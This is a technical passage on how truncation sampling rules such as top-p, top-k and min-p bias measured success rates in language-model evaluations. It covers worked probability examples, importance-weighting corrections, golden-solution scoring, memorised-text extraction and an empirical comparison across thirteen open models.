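A real decoder truncates every step. The total bias is the sum of the one-step changes, averaged over runs of the truncated decoder:

truncation bias = average over truncated runs of Σₜ (1 − mₜ) × (Aₜ − Rₜ)

The truncated decoder determines which contexts the run reaches, but Aₜ and Rₜ are still defined assuming plain sampling after step t.

To prove it, let vₜ be the chance that an answer passes if plain sampling takes over after the first t tokens. Then v₀ is the plain success rate. v_L is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, so its average over truncated runs is the truncated success rate. The bias is therefore the average of v_L − v₀, and v_L − v₀ is the sum of the changes in v at each step. Just before step t, v equals mₜAₜ + (1 − mₜ)Rₜ. After the truncated decoder draws a token, v is Aₜ on average. The average change at step t is therefore (1 − mₜ)(Aₜ −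 Rₜ), as in the one-step rule.

This is an instance of the performance-difference lemma from reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn to choose actions. The lemma compares two policies, or rules for choosing actions, through their differences at each step. Here each token is an action and each decoder setting is a policy. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) counts the lemma among the field's most basic tools for analysing learning algorithms. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022), which traces the lemma to Kakade and Langford (2002), states it in nearly the form used here, multiplying the change in action probabilities by the old policy's values and averaging over the situations that the new policy reaches. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) proves a version for a fixed number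 of stages, which suits answers with a length limit.

### A long solution with a fatal tail

Suppose a task needs a 500-token solution, and at every step 0.2% of the probability is on tokens that ruin the answer beyond repair. If the decoder draws none of them, the answer passes 60% of the time.

Plain sampling avoids the fatal tokens for all 500 steps with probability 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so it succeeds about 22% of the time. A rule that removes exactly the fatal tokens succeeds 60% of the time. The truncation bias is 38 percentage points, and all of it is gain because no passing answer contained a removed token. Each of the 500 steps contributes very little, from 0.04 percentage points at the first step to 0.12 at the last.

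The plain success rate depends heavily on the length of the answer and on the fatal probability per step. With the truncated rate still at 60%, it would be:

| Fatal probability per step | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 57% | 47% | 22% |
| 0.2% | 49% | 22% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 36% | 5% | 0.003% |

A real truncation rule would probably remove only some of the fatal tokens. If it removed half of the fatal tokens' total probability in the 500-token case, the success rate would be about 36%.

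Something like this does happen at high temperatures. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, ran thirteen open models on ordinary test questions under plain sampling at several temperatures. Six of them lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that calls for a chain of reasoning, when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. They more often hit the length limit or never stated an answer, while finished wrong answers became no more frequent. A second model labelled a sample of the outputs without being given their temperature, and it classed every Llama-3.1-8B output that had hit the limit at 1.3 as degenerate text. For three of the six models, the answers that finished at 1.3 were about as accurate as greedy decoding on the same questions, as the worked case assumes. The other three were less accurate even when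 they finished.

La Rosa's figures allow a rough check on the invented 0.2%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of outputs that hit the limit rose by 75 percentage points, and answers to these questions typically took about 400 tokens at the lower temperature. If every token had the same chance of being fatal, that chance would have to be about 0.35% to ruin three quarters of 400-token answers. This estimate comes from one of the most fragile models, run at a temperature above the usual defaults, so 0.2% is probably too high for most models at temperature 1.

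### A solution behind a refusal

In the next example, the same solution has one extra token in front of it. At that token, the model refuses with probability 0.995 and starts the solution with probability 0.005. A refusal always fails, while starting the solution leads to the same 500 steps as before.

| Setting | Keeps the 0.005 token? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | yes | 0.11% |
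| Top-k, k = 40, if it also removes the fatal tail | yes | 0.30% |
| Top-p, P = 0.95 | no | 0 |
| Min-p, α = 0.05 | no | 0 |

Plain sampling starts the solution once in 200 attempts and finishes it in 22% of those cases. Top-k keeps the second-ranked token whatever its probability, so it starts the solution equally often, but it finishes 60% of the time because it removes the improbable tokens that would ruin the solution. Top-p with a threshold of 0.95 keeps only the refusal token, which has probability 0.995, and deletes the only token that could lead to success. Min-p at 0.05 also deletes that token, because its probability of 0.005 is below the cutoff of 0.05 × 0.995, or just under 0.05.

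For top-p, only the first step contributes to the sum over steps. The kept mass there is 0.995, A is 0 and R is 0.22, so truncation lowers the success rate by 0.11 points, from 0.11% to zero. Removing the fatal tail at later steps would raise the success rate, but no truncated run reaches those steps. An evaluator who added up the one-step changes along plain runs would wrongly include those later gains.

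Near the cutoff, a small change in the model's confidence can determine whether truncation raises or lowers the measured success rate. If the probability of refusal were 0.94, both top-p and min-p would keep the other token, and if they also removed the fatal tail, the measured rate would be 3.6%, against a plain rate of 1.3%. At 0.96, both would delete the other token, and the measured rate would be zero, against a plain rate of 0.9%. A little extra training could produce this two-point difference between versions of a model, and the drop from 3.6% to zero would make the improvement in safety look far bigger than it was.

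Research on memorised text shows how a single token can block a success. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave a 12-billion-parameter model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. In one example, the correct token was the model's first choice at every step but one, where it ranked second. Greedy decoding chose the other token at that step, and its output continued to diverge from the passage. Top-k sampling with k = 40 and temperature 1 reproduced the whole passage with probability 16.2%. Truncation to one token therefore gives a success rate of zero on a task that a looser setting passes about one time in six. The plain rate would be somewhat below 16.2%, since top-k had already multiplied the passage's probability by 1/W(y). *Estimating near-verbatim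 extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) makes the more general point that greedy decoding can miss memorised text that the model has a high chance of producing.

### How large the effect can get

Truncation can't create a success that is impossible under plain sampling, because q(y) is positive only where p(y) is positive. This guarantee is weak because the softmax gives every token some probability, so a task is impossible under plain sampling only if no answer within the length limit would pass. The practical question is how much truncation can multiply a very small success rate.

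Top-p sampling keeps at least P of the probability mass at every step, so W(y) is at least P^L for an answer of L tokens, and truncation can multiply the success rate by at most 1/P^L. With P = 0.95 and L = 100, this limit is about 170, so a success rate of one in a billion without truncation could rise to at most about one in six million.

Gareev and colleagues prove a related bound on the average logarithmic difference between ordinary truncation and their proportional version. For 100 tokens at P = 0.95, the limit is 5.1 in natural logarithms, or again a factor of about 170. They also show that for some models the difference grows in proportion to the length of the text.

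The factor of 170 is a worst case. It requires top-p to remove a full 5% of the probability at each of the 100 steps along the passing answers without removing any passing answer. Top-p usually keeps more than its target, because the last token it adds takes the total past P, and where the model is nearly certain of the next token it may remove almost nothing. If it kept a geometric mean of 99.5% of the probability per step, the factor over 100 tokens would be 1.65. For the 500-token solution above, the actual factor was 2.7, while the bound for top-p at 0.95 is more than 100 billion, which is too loose to be useful.

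Min-p and top-k don't guarantee a fixed kept mass, so any bound for them has to come from the kept masses along actual runs.

Truncation can lower a success rate all the way to zero. The asymmetry between its upward and downward effects is easy to miss when results are in percentage points. On a task with a plain success rate of 0.11%, truncation can't lower the score by more than 0.11 points, which hardly affects the average of a test suite. But it can keep a hazard that a persistent user would eventually encounter from ever appearing in the evaluation. An average over tasks can hide this completely. On a suite made up of the two worked cases, plain sampling scores 11% and top-p scores 30% if it removes the fatal tail, even though top-p has made one of the two tasks impossible.

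### Errors the model can recover from

Many tail tokens don't ruin everything after them, contrary to the assumption in the first worked case. A model may misspell a word and carry on, or make an arithmetic slip and then correct it.

Suppose instead that each tail token multiplies the chance of eventual success by some fraction ρ. The plain success rate in the 500-token case becomes 0.6 × (1 − 0.002 × (1 − ρ))⁵⁰⁰. At ρ = 0.5 it is 36%, and at ρ = 0.9 it is 54%, which leaves a bias of only 6 points. At ρ = 1, removing the tail tokens doesn't change the success rate because they are harmless.

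La Rosa also compared truncation with plain sampling on six models whose accuracy held up as the temperature rose. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, none of the truncation rules produced a clear improvement. The experiment can't show whether this is because tail tokens are mostly recoverable or because they are too rare to matter. The result does suggest that the 38-point gain in the worked case is a poor guide to ordinary settings.

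Truncation can also remove the tokens a model needs to recover, for example from the repetitive text that Hewitt and colleagues got with top-p. Suppose a model is stuck in a loop with 100 tokens left. At each step, the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.97, and the other 3% is spread over tokens that break out of it, after which the answer passes 30% of the time. Under plain sampling, the model breaks out before the end with probability 0.95 and so succeeds 29% of the time. Under top-p at 0.95 or min-p at 0.05, it never breaks out and so never succeeds. Truncating only the first of these steps lowers the success rate by just 0.04 percentage points, because the model still has 99 chances to escape. Truncating only the last step lowers it by 0.9 points.

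The constant 3% overstates how easily plain sampling leaves a loop. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p, reports that a repeated phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, so a real loop gets harder to leave.

### Many ways to succeed

When a task has many solutions, truncation can delete most of them without changing the pass rate. Suppose a rule removes 1% of the probability at each of 500 steps, and the removed tokens are just as good as the kept ones, such as alternative names for a variable in a program. About 99.3% of the passing completions contain at least one removed token, so truncation deletes nearly all of them. But the pass rate stays the same, because A equals R at every step and rescaling makes each surviving completion about 150 times as probable. The share of successful answers that a rule deletes is therefore a poor measure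 of bias.

The argument fails if the alternatives are individually improbable but more likely to succeed than the model's most probable approach. Suppose the model starts with a standard method 80% of the time, and this method passes 10% of the time. The other 20% is split equally among ten less common methods, each of which passes 50% of the time. Plain sampling then succeeds 18% of the time. The table shows what happens if the decoder truncates only this first choice.

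| Rule | Uncommon methods kept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 10 of 10 | 18% |
| Top-p, P = 0.95 | 8 of 10 | 16.7% |
| Min-p, α = 0.05 | none | 10% |

Min-p compares each method's probability separately with that of the most probable option, so it deletes all ten, however large their combined probability. Top-p adds up the methods' probabilities and keeps eight, because it takes that many to reach its target.

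Reproducing memorised text is at the other extreme, because only one string passes. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that if any token of the target falls outside the top k, the target's probability under top-k can't be calculated. In effect the probability is zero, however likely the other tokens are. Hazardous-capability tasks lie in between. A capture-the-flag task may allow several routes into a system, but every route ends with the same secret string. A question about a laboratory procedure might have one acceptable reagent and many acceptable ways of mentioning it. If the model could also name the reagent in a different sentence, that possibility counts towards A and reduces the loss. Estimating how much it counts means following whole answers, which runs into the difficulty that Hewitt and colleagues acknowledged.

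### Agents that can try again

If a stray token makes an agent's command malformed, the environment returns an error message and the model can correct itself in the next round. Because the model can recover from some tokens that would otherwise make the run fail, truncation helps less. The wasted round still uses part of the run's token budget, however.

Suppose the agent can detect that its 500-token solution has failed and start again, with each try independent of the last. Within three tries, plain sampling succeeds 53% of the time and the truncated decoder 94%. Within ten, the success rates are 92% and over 99.9%. The gap grows slightly from 38 points with one try to 41 with three, then shrinks to 8 with ten, so a few retries don't necessarily make the choice of decoder less important.

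Retrying doesn't help if truncation has removed the tokens needed for success. Suppose the test software responds to each refusal or failed solution by asking the model to continue, for up to 50 rounds, and the probabilities are the same in every round. In the refusal case, plain sampling then succeeds in about 5% of runs and top-k at 40 in about 14%, while top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05 still succeed in none. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the probabilities don't change. Earlier refusals in the context may make the model more likely to refuse again. Alternatively, a new error message may make a previously improbable command the obvious next step, so a token that truncation removed in round one could survive in round two.

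Some mistakes are impossible to recover from, even with unlimited rounds. Yang and colleagues, who study rare failures of this kind, give the examples of deleting a production database and making an irreversible financial transaction. In a cybersecurity test, the equivalent might be a command that crashes the target machine. R is zero for tokens that lead to such mistakes, so truncating them raises the success rate however many rounds are left.

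No published study appears to have measured how often agents recover from improbable tokens, but long successful runs limit how common fatal ones can be. For an agent that generates 100,000 tokens to succeed at least half the time, the chance of drawing a fatal token must be below about seven in a million per token. At the 0.2% of the first worked case, the agent would almost never get through 5,000 tokens without drawing a fatal one. So if agents succeed this often at this length, either the decoder is removing nearly all the fatal tokens or the model recovers from nearly all the stray tokens it draws. Switching to plain sampling would make the success rate collapse only in the first situation.

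## Converting results between truncated and plain sampling

An evaluator can sometimes estimate the success rate under one sampling setting from runs made under another. Importance weighting does this by multiplying each result by the ratio of the sampled answer's probability under the target distribution to its probability under the distribution that produced it. Plain runs can give an unbiased estimate of a truncated rate, but truncated runs give only a range for the plain rate because they never include the answers that truncation removed.

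### Weights and the support condition

Suppose an evaluator draws n answers from a distribution b and wants the success rate under a distribution a. The estimate is

rate under a ≈ (1/n) × Σ [a(yᵢ) / b(yᵢ)] × pass(yᵢ)

where pass(yᵢ) is 1 if the grader passes answer yᵢ and 0 otherwise. If b produces an answer twice as often as a would, each appearance of that answer counts half.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. The estimate is unbiased if b can produce every answer that a can, which is called the support condition. Yang and colleagues give a weaker version that is enough for a pass rate. It requires only that b can produce every passing answer that a can, since a failing answer adds zero whatever its weight.

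Plain sampling can produce anything that truncated sampling at the same temperature can, so an evaluator can convert plain results into truncated ones. The reverse conversion fails whenever truncation removes a passing answer. An evaluator can also convert between two truncation rules if the rule used for sampling keeps every token that the other keeps. For example, runs under top-k at 40 can give the rate under top-k at 20, but not the reverse.

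The same formula works for agents. Angell and colleagues write the weight for a conversation as the product of the ratios for the model's turns only. The environment responds to a given command with the same probabilities under either setting, so its factors cancel. For a model that reasons before answering, the weight must include the reasoning tokens, even if the grader reads only the final answer.

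### From plain runs to a truncated rate

Truncation divides a surviving answer's probability by W(y), the product of the kept masses along it. The weight of a plain run is therefore 1/W(y) if all its tokens survive and 0 if any does not:

truncated rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ 1/W(yᵢ), over plain runs that passed and survive

In the earlier example, truncation raised the success rate from 20% to 25%. Out of 1,000 plain runs, about 200 would pass, and 150 of those would survive, each with a W of 0.6. Each surviving run then counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67, successes, for a total of 250, which matches the expected 25%.

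One batch of plain runs can be reused for any number of truncation rules. For each rule, the evaluator needs to know at every step whether the rule keeps the drawn token and the total probability of all the tokens it keeps. That total depends on more than the drawn token, so the log has to include the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step, down to the cutoff. If evaluators can run the model, they can instead feed the saved text back in and recompute every distribution in one pass.

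Recomputed probabilities can differ slightly from the originals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 book, describes such numerical mismatches between systems that handle the same text during training and uses importance weights to correct for them. A tiny difference could move a token across a cutoff and change a run's weight to zero. As a check, the evaluator can average the weights of all the plain runs, including those of failed runs and counting removed runs as zero. The average should be close to 1, because the truncated probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1.

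### From truncated runs to a range

To convert from truncated to plain sampling, each run is weighted by W(y). Averaging W(y) over the truncated runs, with failures counted as zero, estimates the probability that plain sampling produces a passing answer that truncated sampling could also produce. This probability is a lower bound on the plain success rate because it excludes passing answers that contain a removed token.

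The truncated runs do reveal how much probability is missing. The average of W(y) over all the runs, passing and failing, estimates the total plain probability of every answer that survives. The remainder belongs to answers that truncation removed. If all of those would have failed, the plain rate equals the lower bound, and if all would have passed, it is higher by the whole remainder:

mean of W × pass ≤ plain rate ≤ mean of W × pass + (1 − mean of W)

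In the 500-token case, where truncation removes 0.2% of the probability at every step, W is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.37, for every surviving answer. The truncated pass rate is 60%, so the lower bound is 0.6 × 0.37, or about 22%. Adding the missing 63% of the probability gives an upper bound of about 85%. The true plain rate was 22% only because every removed token was assumed to cause failure. If the removed tokens had led to success more often than the kept ones, the same truncated runs would have been compatible with a plain rate of 80%.

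This range always contains the truncated pass rate. W is never above 1, so weighting can't increase the share of successes, and the lower bound is at or below the truncated rate. Weighting can't increase the share of failures either, so the upper bound, which is 1 minus the weighted share of failures, is at or above the truncated rate. Truncated runs alone therefore can't show whether truncation raised or lowered the score. More runs make the estimates of both bounds more precise but don't close the gap between them.

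A modified decoder could get around this by occasionally sampling without truncation. When Angell and colleagues sample from an altered model, they similarly mix in a share α of the original model's distribution at each token, and any α above zero satisfies the support condition. If a decoder mixed 10% plain sampling into truncated sampling in the 500-token case, about 9.5% of runs would contain a removed token. Runs with one removed token would have a weight of about 4.1, and runs with none about 0.41. The weighted average would be an unbiased estimate of the plain rate.

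### Long outputs

The missing probability grows with the length of the answer, because W is a product with one factor per token. With a truncated pass rate of 60% and the same share of probability removed at every step, the plain rate could lie anywhere in these ranges:

| Probability removed per step | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 57–62% | 47–69% | 22–85% |
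| 0.2% | 49–67% | 22–85% | 1–99% |
| 0.5% | 36–76% | 5–97% | 0.003–99.998% |

If an agent generates 100,000 tokens and truncation removes 0.01% of the probability at each step, W is about 0.00005, so the range runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

Length also makes it harder to estimate the truncated rate from plain runs. The support condition holds in this direction, but the estimate can use only runs that contain no removed token. Of 1,000 plain runs, about 370 meet that requirement in the 500-token case, but only about 18 do at 2,000 tokens.

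In that example all the survivors at a given length have the same weight. Real answers pass through different contexts and lose different amounts of probability, and Yang and colleagues point out that modest differences at individual steps can multiply into extremely uneven weights over a long output. A common way to measure the unevenness is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

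If all the surviving runs have equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of survivors. But if 99 of 100 surviving runs have a weight of 2 and the other has a weight of 200, the effective sample size is about 4, and whether that one run passed matters about as much as the results of the other 99 combined. Yang and colleagues also calculate the effective sample size over only the samples in which the event of interest occurred. For a pass rate, those are the successes, the only runs whose weights enter the estimate.

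A high effective sample size can be misleading, although a low one is a clear warning. The truncated runs in the 500-token case all have a weight of 0.37, so their effective sample size equals the number of runs, even though truncation excludes 63% of the plain distribution's probability. Yang and colleagues warn that the measure can stay high when the samples miss important routes to an event, and they treat it only as coarse feedback. Plain runs can likewise miss rare survivors with very large weights. The average weight will then usually be below 1, which is another reason to check it.

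One remedy for extreme weights is to cap them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as trading a small bias for bounded variance. The technique is called truncated importance sampling, although it truncates weights rather than tokens. Capping the weight of 200 at 10 would raise the effective sample size in the example from 4 to about 87. A cap can only lower the estimated success rate, so the direction of the added bias is known.

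### Scoring a known solution

Weighting can't help when no runs succeed. Google DeepMind had this problem in its 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, which included tasks on self-proliferation, a model's ability to spread and sustain itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which reanalyses one of these tasks, reports that two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unguided runs at each of the task's four milestones, even though every run began with the earlier milestones already completed.

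Phuong and colleagues had two further methods for such cases. In one, called expert best-of-N, the model proposes several continuations at each step, and a human expert picks the most probable one that would make progress. If that is the i-th most probable continuation, the estimated success rate is multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)). Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, show that this amounts to importance weighting with the wrong weight. The factor is at most 1/2, even at a step where nearly every continuation would work. Ten such steps would bring the estimate below one in a thousand for a model that almost always succeeds. When they tried the method on tasks whose real success rates they had measured, the estimates were consistently too low and showed little correlation with the real rates.

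The last resort was the golden-solution method. A person writes out one complete solution, including the commands and any scratchpad reasoning. The evaluator feeds this text to the model and records the probability the model gives to each token of the solution, given everything before it, including the outputs of tools. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the model would produce exactly that solution:

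P(golden solution) = Π p(xⱼ | all earlier text)

The product includes the probabilities of the tokens the model would have to write, but not of the tool outputs. In a test environment that always responds the same way to the same actions, the product is a lower bound on the success rate under plain sampling, because that rate is the sum of the probabilities of all passing solutions, including this one.

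The bound can be extremely loose, so a tiny value is not evidence that a model is safe. If the tokens of a 500-token solution have a geometric mean probability of 0.8, the product of their probabilities is below 10⁻⁴⁸. Much of that reduction comes from choices that don't affect success, such as how to name a file or word a comment. If a solution involved 50 choices between two equally likely and equally good options, about 10¹⁵ versions of it would work, and the golden solution would be only one of them.

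Højmark and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem with milestones. Requiring the model to solve a task through prescribed steps excludes solutions that use other steps. When they graded runs only on the final answer, the measured success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval on seven of ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated that rate.

A known solution can help explain why a truncated evaluation scored zero. The evaluator can check each token of the solution against the truncation rule. If the rule keeps every token, the truncated success rate is above zero, and the runs missed the solution by chance. If it discards any token, that solution was impossible under truncation, though others might still be possible.

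In the refusal case, the check would fail at the first token of the solution, which has a probability of 0.005. The evaluator can then force that token and let the model continue under plain sampling. If 22 of 100 continuations pass, answers that begin with the removed token contribute about 0.005 × 0.22, or 0.11%, to the plain success rate. This is a far better lower bound than the golden solution's probability, because it includes every way of finishing the task from that point. Without forcing the token, plain sampling would need about 900 runs to produce one expected success. If the removed token came later in the solution, the evaluator would also have to multiply by the probability of reaching it.

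### Memorised text

When only one string counts as a success, the same kind of product gives the exact success rate. Hayes and colleagues calculated their figures for memorised passages this way and call the method probabilistic extraction. They feed the known passage into the model, apply the chosen sampler to the probabilities at each position and sum the logarithms of the correct tokens' probabilities. To check the method, they generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated ones.

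Truncation happens after the model has computed its scores, so evaluators can recalculate the result for other settings with little extra compute. Hayes and colleagues did this for 10,000 email passages from the training data of a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Roughly 9,000 of the passages had a probability of exactly zero under top-k sampling with k set to 40, but none did under plain sampling at temperature 1. Most of the 9,000 were probably so unlikely under plain sampling that the difference would never matter in practice, but evaluators couldn't have identified which ones from the truncated results alone.

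They also found that extraction rates do not consistently rise or fall as k increases, because a larger k makes some passages less likely and allows others that a smaller k ruled out.

The shortcut stops working once near-matches count. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has about 1.6 million variants that differ in a single token, so Hayes and colleagues suggest sampling instead. They also suggest that future work could apply their method to other target sequences, including harmful ones. But a hazardous task usually has far more than 1.6 million acceptable answers, so the method would suit a question with one short correct answer much better than an open-ended agent task.

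### When the probabilities are hidden

All these calculations need the model's token probabilities. An evaluator who uses the model through its provider's API may get only some of them, or none.

An evaluator can sometimes compute W from a list of the most likely tokens and their probabilities at each step. If the list extends past the truncation cutoff, it contains every kept token, and at temperature 1 the evaluator can add up their probabilities to get the exact kept mass. At other temperatures, the evaluator can still use a list of temperature-1 probabilities to identify the tokens min-p keeps, because that depends only on ratios, but can't calculate the kept mass, which depends on the entire vocabulary. W can't be recovered if the API reports probabilities after truncation and rescaling, because they sum to one at every step, or if it hides the model's reasoning tokens, because their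 factors are missing from the product.

Without token probabilities, the evaluator can't calculate W and can infer almost nothing about the plain rate from a pass rate measured under truncation. Top-p is a partial exception, because it keeps at least P of the probability at every step. For 10-token answers sampled with top-p at 0.95, W is at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so a truncated pass rate of 60% implies a plain rate between 36% and 76%. For 500-token answers with the same truncated pass rate, the lower bound on the plain rate is about four in a trillion.

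To score a known solution, the evaluator needs probabilities for text it supplies, not just for text the model generates. Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights because it alters internal activations, but they suggest that later versions might need only next-token probabilities and prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer for it. That access would be enough to score the solution, one token at a time if necessary. With prefilling alone, the evaluator could still force a suspected token and find that 22 of 100 continuations pass. But without the token's probability of 0.005, it couldn't tell whether an ordinary user would get that token once in 200 attempts or once in 200 million.

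## Measured effects on tasks with checkable answers

Running the same questions under plain and truncated sampling measures truncation bias directly, without needing token probabilities. La Rosa did this with ordinary test questions. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, truncation made no clear difference to most of the models. At 1.3, it raised the scores of models whose output was becoming incoherent, in one case by more than 40 percentage points.

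### Thirteen models in one pipeline

The experiment's thirteen models had 1.7 to 12 billion parameters and produced 232,700 graded answers. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numeric answers. La Rosa used 50 questions from each, asked the models to reason before giving a final answer, and ran every sampled setting three times per question. La Rosa kept the prompts, length limits and grading rules the same throughout. The inference software also stayed the same, except in one check, because other researchers had found that changing it shifts scores even under greedy decoding.

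Ten of the models ran under eight decoder settings. Two were greedy decoding and plain sampling. Four applied the temperature and then one truncation rule: top-p at 0.95, top-k at 40, min-p at 0.05, or top-nσ with n = 1. The last two applied top-p or min-p before the temperature.

Three of the ten models in the truncation comparison were included only because they had already lost accuracy at high temperature, so an average over all ten would exaggerate the benefit of truncation. La Rosa set the rule for including them before testing them. A model qualified if, when temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, its accuracy fell by at least 15 points, the share of its answers reaching the length limit rose by at least 20 points, or the share stating a final answer in the requested form fell by at least 20 points. The second and third criteria don't require knowing the correct answers.

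The six models that lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro were three Llama models, Hermes-3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and OLMo-3-7B. La Rosa calls these six fragile and calls the other seven, which lost at most 10 points, robust. On GSM8K, only two of the Llama models had large losses, of 30 and 38 points. GSM8K answers are about half as long as MMLU-Pro answers (a median of 212 tokens, against 398), so the decoder has fewer chances in each one to draw a token that ruins the answer.

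A model's size and age alone don't explain how fragile it is. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in later training, yet Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama lost 38. Of two models released in 2026, Qwen3.5-9B lost 29 points and Gemma-4-E4B lost 5. The software doesn't explain the losses either. La Rosa reran Llama-3.2-3B in a different inference program with the official weights, and the model lost 40 points on GSM8K and 36 on MMLU-Pro, almost the same as before.

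### What truncation changed

Each comparison in this table is between one truncation rule and plain sampling, with the same model, benchmark and temperature. The table covers the four rules that apply the temperature before truncating.

| Models | Temperature | Comparisons | Largest gain (points) | Upper bound on largest gain | Intervals wholly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six robust models | 0.7 and 1.0 | 96 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 1 |
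| Six robust models | 1.3 | 48 | 9.0 | not computed | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 and 1.0 | 16 | 11.2 | 16.8 | 6 |
| Three other fragile models | 0.7 and 1.0 | 48 | 8.0 | 18.0 | 2 |
| Three other fragile models | 1.3 | 24 | 21.3 | 32.7 | 20 |

The upper bound is needed because the largest of 96 noisy differences will usually look like a gain even if truncation does nothing. La Rosa repeatedly resampled the 50 questions, recalculated all the differences and recorded the largest. For the robust models at 0.7 and 1.0, the largest difference exceeded 9.0 points in only 5% of the resamples. So the experiment found no clear gain, but it can't rule out a gain of several points.

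The bound covers only gains. An evaluator worried about understating a hazard also needs to know how much truncation can lower a score, but La Rosa didn't calculate a bound for losses. The largest observed loss in those 96 comparisons was 4.5 points, for top-p on Mistral-7B's GSM8K answers at 0.7. Three of the 96 intervals lay entirely below zero and one entirely above. If truncation had no effect, one would expect two or three on each side by chance.

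The two settings that truncate first give another estimate of the noise. At temperature 1.0, dividing the token scores by the temperature changes nothing, so truncating before or after that step is the same procedure. Gemma-3-12B scored 67.0% on MMLU-Pro with one order of min-p and 63.7% with the other. This 3.3-point difference can only be sampling noise, and it is as large as the largest gain for the robust models at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0.

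The same caution applies to the largest gain La Rosa found on the three other fragile models at ordinary temperatures. Hermes-3 gained 12 points on MMLU-Pro at temperature 0.7 when top-p was applied before the temperature. Applying the temperature first deletes more tokens at 0.7, so if deleting the tail had caused the gain, that order should have produced a similar one. Instead, Hermes-3 lost 1.3 points. The 12-point gain was also the largest of 72 comparisons, so chance is a likely explanation.

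Llama-3.1-8B differs from the robust Gemma-3-12B. These are both models' MMLU-Pro scores in percent, each averaged over copies of the model stored at four levels of numerical precision.

| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B, T = 0.7 / 1.0 / 1.3 | Gemma-3-12B, T = 0.7 / 1.0 / 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 47.8 / 39.7 / 7.0 | 63.7 / 66.7 / 60.0 |
| Top-p, P = 0.95 | 51.3 / 46.0 / 16.0 | 65.7 / 66.7 / 63.8 |
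| Top-k, k = 40 | 51.2 / 43.3 / 26.8 | 64.3 / 62.8 / 63.7 |
| Min-p, α = 0.05 | 51.2 / 50.8 / 39.5 | 65.3 / 67.0 / 65.5 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 51.0 / 50.5 / 48.8 | 65.2 / 65.8 / 65.8 |

At temperature 1.0, min-p and top-nσ each raised Llama's score by about 11 points. An evaluator who used min-p at that temperature would report about 51% for a model that passes about 40% of the time under plain sampling. Temperature 1.0 is a common default, so an ordinary evaluation could have this bias. Greedy decoding scored 54.0%, higher than any of the sampled settings.

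At a temperature of 1.3, the choice of rule matters far more. Llama scored 7.0% with plain sampling, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Top-p raised the score by only 9 points, while top-nσ raised it by nearly 42, back to its level at 0.7. This fits the fact that the set of tokens top-p keeps grows with temperature, while the set top-nσ keeps does not. Applying top-p before temperature prevents that growth, and doing so raised the score from 16.0% to 37.5%.

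La Rosa tested each rule at only one parameter value and doesn't rank them. For every fragile model that ran with truncation, the best rule at temperature 1.3 brought accuracy to within six points of its level at 0.7. But the best rule was identified from these same scores, so a rule chosen in advance would recover less.

The robust models also break down at high enough temperatures. In a separate run, Gemma-3-12B lost 39 points on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 1.5, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 40. By 2.0 both scored zero under plain sampling. La Rosa counts a model as collapsed when its accuracy falls below half its level at 0.7. By that measure, top-p delayed the collapse in half of the model-benchmark combinations, min-p delayed it further, and top-nσ prevented it in all of them up to 2.0. Robustness therefore depends on the temperature, and a high enough temperature could give any of these models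 a large truncation bias.

Across models, tasks and temperatures, truncation raised scores most where plain sampling had fallen furthest below greedy decoding. The correlation between the gain and the earlier loss is 0.89, using the best truncation rule in each case. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both quantities subtract the same plain-sampling score. If that score is low by chance, both look larger, even if truncation has no effect. La Rosa therefore treats the correlation as descriptive.

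### Broken output and answers that ran out of room

In the six fragile models, the share of outputs that hit the length limit or contained no answer the grader could read rose by 26 to 78 percentage points between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3. One of the Llama outputs starts with a method for valuing a company's inventory and ends in a string of unrelated words. Removing the tail helps here because the improbable tokens in it lead to this kind of text.

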